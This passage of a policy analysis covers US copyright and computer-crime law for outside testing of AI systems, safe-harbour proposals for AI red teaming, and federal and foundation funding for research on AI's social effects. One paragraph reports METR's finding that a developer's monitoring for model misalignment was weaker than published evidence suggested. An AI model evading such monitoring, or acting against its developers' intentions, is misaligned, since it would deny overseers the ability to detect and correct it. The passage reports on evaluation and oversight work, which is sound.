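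A federal regulation had already linked the CFAA and the DMCA in 2015, before the AI100 panel paired them in its recommendation. A later policy that mentions both laws therefore may not reflect the panel's influence, even though the pairing seemed to be the most distinctive detail in the recommendation.

The security exemption, like the Justice Department's policy, covers security flaws and does not mention bias. In the review that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would cover bias research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that he wanted permission to bypass access controls on generative AI platforms to study their biases, and to share the findings and methods. The Copyright Office classed the request as AI "trustworthiness" research. The National Telecommunications and Information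 Administration, which advises the Register on behalf of the Commerce Department, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research.

Supporters argued that outsiders need to test models for bias and other harmful outputs without risking a lawsuit, and that the security exemption did not clearly protect them. But "trustworthiness" is a much looser term than "security flaw", and the methods that expose bias may also extract copyrighted material from a model. Copyright owners sent witnesses to the Office's hearing in April 2024.

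The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reported that one reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred this research. Perlmutter also found that the researchers' difficulties came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption would let researchers bypass access controls, but it could not make a company reopen a closed account. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Perlmutter stressed that refusals were based on the statute's legal and evidentiary requirements, not the merits of the activity.

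Some of the people who lost were pleased with the reasoning. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale "actually good news" because the Office had made clear that common techniques for testing AI do not by themselves violate section 1201. Courts may give weight to the Office's view but don't have to follow it. The refusal also meant that researchers who need to decrypt software to look for bias had no exemption written for that purpose.

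In the review now under way, the Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The security research exemption is among those set for renewal (Gayed, 2026, *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*) and would then last until October 2030. The Office also received 25 petitions for new or broader exemptions. Those that Gayed describes concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair.

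The same notice confirms that academic researchers at nonprofit institutions may, within limits, break digital locks on published works to assemble training data for AI models. Copyright law is therefore clearer about whether they may build a model than about whether they may break into a company's model to check it for bias. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, and the first comments on the proposed classes are due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

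Neither the National AI Initiative Act nor the 2023 executive order amended the CFAA or section 1201. An executive order could not have done so, because only Congress can change a statute.

### Contracts and closed accounts

Most of the remaining legal risk in the hiring test comes from the contract. The researcher accepted terms that require a real name and then broke them. The company can close the accounts immediately without going to court. It can also sue, though it might struggle to prove much loss from a few dozen fictitious job seekers.

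A company can lose under the CFAA and still win for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did against hiQ Labs, which sold analyses of LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ's automated copying of public profiles probably did not violate the CFAA. That November, a district judge ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. The terms apply to academics as well as businesses, though a court might have more sympathy for an academic.

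Companies have also closed researchers' accounts. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data that volunteers had agreed to share. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was testing whether the generator would reproduce frames from films. Major AI developers' terms of use can also forbid research that the panel wanted the law to permit. For example, OpenAI's terms prohibit reverse engineering its models or bypassing its safety measures.

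### Proposals for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing what they find. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies would vet researchers in advance, and anyone whose account a company suspended could appeal and receive an explanation. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

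The second commitment matters because a promise not to sue is little use to a researcher who can't log in. Many companies already offered legal protection for security research, but it was often unclear in scope or excluded work on bias and other harmful outputs. Some also ran access programmes for selected researchers. Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chooses who takes part and may favour people unlikely to embarrass it.

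Companies have reasons to keep restricting outside testing. A researcher trying to make a model explain how to build a weapon looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and a promise of immunity would give the criminal an excuse. Large-scale querying can also help a competitor copy a model. Vetting researchers in advance addresses part of these concerns, but it favours people at well-known universities over freelance journalists, whom the panel had also wanted to protect.

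*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports on more than security, and a central body to pass reports to every developer affected. The central body would help because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

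In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, published a standard version of the legal promise. A company that adopts this safe harbour agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and to waive conflicting terms of service. The scheme is voluntary, so it does not protect a researcher testing a hiring site that has not adopted it.

Recent legislation has focused on what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess the models' risks, but it gives outsiders no right to test them. The federal bills now before Congress concern advanced models, so they probably wouldn't cover the hiring site's software.

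### Access by permission

Some outsiders get far more access than a safe harbour would provide, but only because the company agrees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

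METR also considered examples that are missing from the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Testing through an ordinary account would not have revealed this, which is a strong argument for privileged access. But other researchers cannot check METR's judgement against the same examples, and a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one. Anthropic did at least allow METR to publish a critical verdict.

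Companies have also become less open with everyone else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored major developers on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects on users. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the criteria and the companies covered, but they concluded that transparency had declined. When a company publishes less, outsiders have to learn more by testing its product, which its terms may forbid.

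## Did funding for research on AI's social effects grow?

Funders spend more on studying AI's social effects than they did in 2016, but there is little sign that this research gets a larger share of AI spending. Both measures matter because the panel complained that society was "underinvesting". More money pays for more studies, but there are also more effects to study as companies build and sell more AI. If the research budget doubled while AI investment grew tenfold, the field would fall further behind.

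### Why no budget line gives the answer

The federal budget has no separate account for research on the social effects of AI. A study of whether a hospital's software misjudges the needs of Black patients could count as medical, computing or social research, depending on who pays for it.

Even total federal funding for AI is uncertain. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) put the Pentagon's 2021 request for AI research at $5 billion if every programme that mentioned AI was counted, and at $841 million by the department's own count. The larger figure may include other costs, such as the drones in a project to put AI on drones. The same report put federal AI contracts at $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2020. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which used a different method, found only $3.9 billion for the whole period from 2013 to 2024.

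Sums authorised by statute can also mislead, because Congress may never appropriate them. Even appropriated money reaches researchers only when an agency awards it, often in instalments over several years.

### The federal research plan

The National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the companion to the White House report of October 2016, set out seven strategies for federal research but no budget for any of them. The third strategy was to understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI. It called for research on making systems that are fair, transparent and accountable by design and that follow ethical norms. These are largely engineering problems. The AI100 panel had also asked who should gain from AI's efficiencies and what protection displaced workers deserve, which engineers can't settle.

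The 2019 edition kept the strategy and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry. The 2023 edition came closer to the panel's request by calling for research on AI's broader effects and on how AI systems interact with people and institutions.

The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement plan in April 2025. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that January, still listed the plan as something for OSTP to publish. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported research on how AI systems work, how people can keep control of them and how they withstand attack. It also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The administration therefore favours technical safety research while discouraging attention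 to some social questions.

### What the National AI Initiative Act promised

The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, adopts the panel's funding recommendation more fully than any other US law.

The text, in United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), requires the president to support interdisciplinary research and training that bring computer scientists together with specialists in social science, psychology, ethics and law. It created three bodies or networks to do the work:

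- The National AI Initiative Office, within OSTP, supports the committees that coordinate federal research and acts as a point of contact for agencies, companies and the public.
- The National AI Advisory Committee advises the president on the initiative, including whether it adequately addresses ethical, legal and other societal issues. Its remit also covers who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law, which resembles the panel's question about self-driving cars.
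- A network of research institutes receives grants for five years at a time. An institute devoted to one sector, such as health or farming, must include work on the ethical and societal implications of AI in that sector.

The act also required the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, to create fellowships in technology ethics for professors of law, ethics and social science. The government's strategic plan had to support research on bias and other societal issues, and officials had to update it at least every three years.

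The act authorised about $6.3 billion over five years for four agencies. The NIST figures come from FindLaw's copy of *15 U.S.C. § 278h-1*, a related section of the code.

| Fiscal year | NSF ($m) | Energy Department ($m) | NIST ($m) | NOAA ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 868.0 | 200.0 | 64.0 | 10.0 | 1,142.0 |
| 2022 | 911.4 | 214.0 | 70.4 | – | 1,195.8 |
| 2023 | 957.0 | 229.0 | 77.4 | – | 1,263.4 |
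| 2024 | 1,004.8 | 245.0 | 85.2 | – | 1,335.0 |
| 2025 | 1,055.1 | 262.2 | 93.7 | – | 1,410.9 |

The authorisation for NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, was for a centre to improve its own use of AI. None of the authorisations reserved money for research on social effects, so NSF could have spent all the money left after funding the fellowships and other required programmes on better algorithms.

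Congress also did not appropriate the amounts that the act authorised. It gives NSF most of its research budget as one sum, and the agency decides how much goes to AI. For 2023 NSF requested roughly $730 million for AI, well below the $957 million that the act authorised. Civilian agencies together requested $1.5 billion for AI research in 2021, according to the AI Index, which is more than the act authorised for that year. But that figure includes agencies to which the act assigned nothing, such as the National Institutes of Health, and the agencies had planned the spending before the act passed. It is therefore hard to show that the act produced any extra money.

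### What remains of the act in 2026

The initiative runs until January 2031, but the funding authorisations ended with fiscal year 2025. Congress can still fund a programme whose authorisation has lapsed, and often does. National Taxpayers Union (2026), an advocacy group, argued that Congress should nonetheless renew the act so that federal AI programmes would not depend on each administration's priorities.

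Renewal of the act was still at the stage of hearings and bills in 2026. The January hearing was meant to inform it, and a bill published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu would amend the act and add scholarships in AI and awards for research on AI in education.

The office and the advisory committee still exist, at least formally. In September 2025, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* listed both among ten federal bodies that oversee or advise on AI. It described their duties but not their recent work, and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, though it sent written comments.

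The committee's first report was due by January 2022, but according to GAO the committee wasn't established until April of that year. In July 2026 its web page, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, listed no scheduled meetings and gave members' names only on request. The committee may be working out of sight, but it is supposed to judge whether the government neglects social effects, and that judgement is of little use to the public if nobody sees it.

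### Three programmes

NSF and Amazon announced a programme on fairness in AI in March 2019, almost two years before the act. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. The grants funded work such as detecting bias in systems that make decisions about people and explaining those decisions to the people affected. NSF ran the competition, and Amazon had no part in choosing the winners.

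The closest match to the interdisciplinary teams the panel called for is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland. In May 2023 NSF and NIST awarded it $20 million over five years. Its computer scientists work with lawyers and social scientists, and it studies how people affected by an AI system can help design and govern it. TRAILS was one of seven institutes that shared $140 million that month. Others worked on subjects such as cybersecurity and farming in a changing climate.

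The National AI Research Resource addresses another of the panel's worries, that expertise and data were concentrating in a few large companies. It gives academics computing power and datasets they could not otherwise afford. A task force created by the act estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. NSF opened a pilot a year later that relied heavily on in-kind donations, including $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. NSF has since announced a permanent operations centre, but the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the resource in law, had not passed when the House Science Committee met in January 2026. Sociologists can use the resource to test large models, but it is open to every field, so only part of its cost counts as spending on research into social effects.

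### Cuts proposed, made and reversed

President Trump proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for 2026. The proposal would have kept funding for AI research at its existing level while cutting the social and behavioural sciences. A team of AI researchers and social scientists would therefore have lost much of the funding for its social scientists.

Congress did not agree. According to FAS's *Gil on the Hill*, a stopgap law held most agencies at their 2025 levels until 30 January 2026. Congress then gave NSF $8.75 billion for the year, a cut of about 3 per cent. The administration again proposed cutting the agency by more than half for 2027.

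Other cuts did take effect. From April 2025, NSF terminated more than 1,500 grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and it singled out work on diversity and misinformation. Research on biased algorithms or AI-generated falsehoods can easily fall under one of those headings. The loss to research on AI's effects is hard to measure because a grant on misinformation may not involve AI.

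The courts reversed some of the terminations. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the government to restore the grants of University of California researchers. The order did not cover researchers elsewhere.

Even money that Congress has appropriated may reach researchers slowly. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported in spring 2026 that NSF had lost more than 30 per cent of its staff since January 2025 and was issuing new grants "at a trickle". The president had just dismissed the National Science Board, which oversees the agency and must approve its budget. PBS News' *Trump fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation* (2026) reported that members were notified by email and that the dismissals took effect immediately. Some members told Scientific American that the White House budget office had instructed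 NSF's leaders not to share details of the agency's spending with the board.

### Foundations and their results

The panel also wanted private funding, and some arrived quickly. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, launched in January 2017, raised $26 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's group, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million and the Hewlett Foundation $1 million.

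Etulain, Barry and Horváth evaluated the initiative for the foundation that managed its money. Between 2017 and 2022, the initiative awarded about $23 million to 39 organisations. More than 60 per cent went to the two institutions that ran it, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. The grants produced over 250 publications, with citations ranging from none to thousands.

One in four grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. The changes in the US public sector were all local, such as a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts and a New York City law on police surveillance technology. Much of this evidence came from the grantees, who had reason to present their work favourably and could rarely prove that they had caused a change. But grantees also told Etulain and colleagues that their influence on technology companies might be under-reported. Seven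 grantees, who received 6 per cent of the money, reported no effect beyond the work itself.

The initiative also helped build organisations that outlasted it. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology companies, used its grant as seed funding and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended. The evaluation lists several events as background to the initiative's creation, including the *ProPublica* investigation, the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election, but it does not list AI100's report.

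Recent pledges are much larger. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security, but it funds advocacy and practical projects as well as research. The same month the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Most of that money will probably go to medicine and technical defences, and the foundation set no deadline for spending it.

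### Should researchers take the companies' money?

Amazon's programme with NSF soon drew criticism. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the agency was lending Amazon its legitimacy and weakening public research as a counterweight to industry. A sponsor can influence a field without altering any results, by favouring questions about how to make a product fairer over questions about whether anyone should sell it. Researchers who hope for another grant may also avoid embarrassing the sponsor.

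In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer science professors at four leading universities, most of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This does not show that the money changed the professors' findings.

The best argument for accepting company funding is that there may otherwise be no research. Companies hold the models, the data and much of the computing power, and federal support has become unreliable. Arrangements like NSF's, in which independent reviewers choose the projects, also remove the sponsor's most direct means of control, though the sponsor can still choose the topic.

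Foundation funding is not fully independent either, since some of it comes from technology fortunes. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI, and Benkler co-directed the Berkman Klein Center, which received a large share of the initiative's grants. Researchers are probably safer with several kinds of funder than with a single source that seems independent, because no one funder can then end their work.

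### A comparison for 2025

Stanford HAI estimates that US private investment in AI, meaning money that investors put into AI companies, was $285.9 billion in 2025. This figure understates total investment because it excludes government spending and what large technology companies spend on their own data centres and research.

No comparable total exists for spending on AI's social effects, but Humanity AI was the largest pledge made mainly for this purpose in 2025. The foundations will spend its $500 million over five years. The full pledge equals about $1.75 for every $1,000 of private investment in 2025, and one year's share, $100 million, equals 35 cents. Both figures leave out federal grants and other donors but include Humanity AI's advocacy and cultural projects.

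Only very large omissions would change this conclusion. One per cent of private investment in 2025 was almost $2.9 billion. Stanford HAI counted about $5.9 billion in federal AI grants and contracts in 2024, including those for weapons and medicine, so roughly half of a similar budget would have had to fund research on AI's social effects to reach even that 1 per cent.
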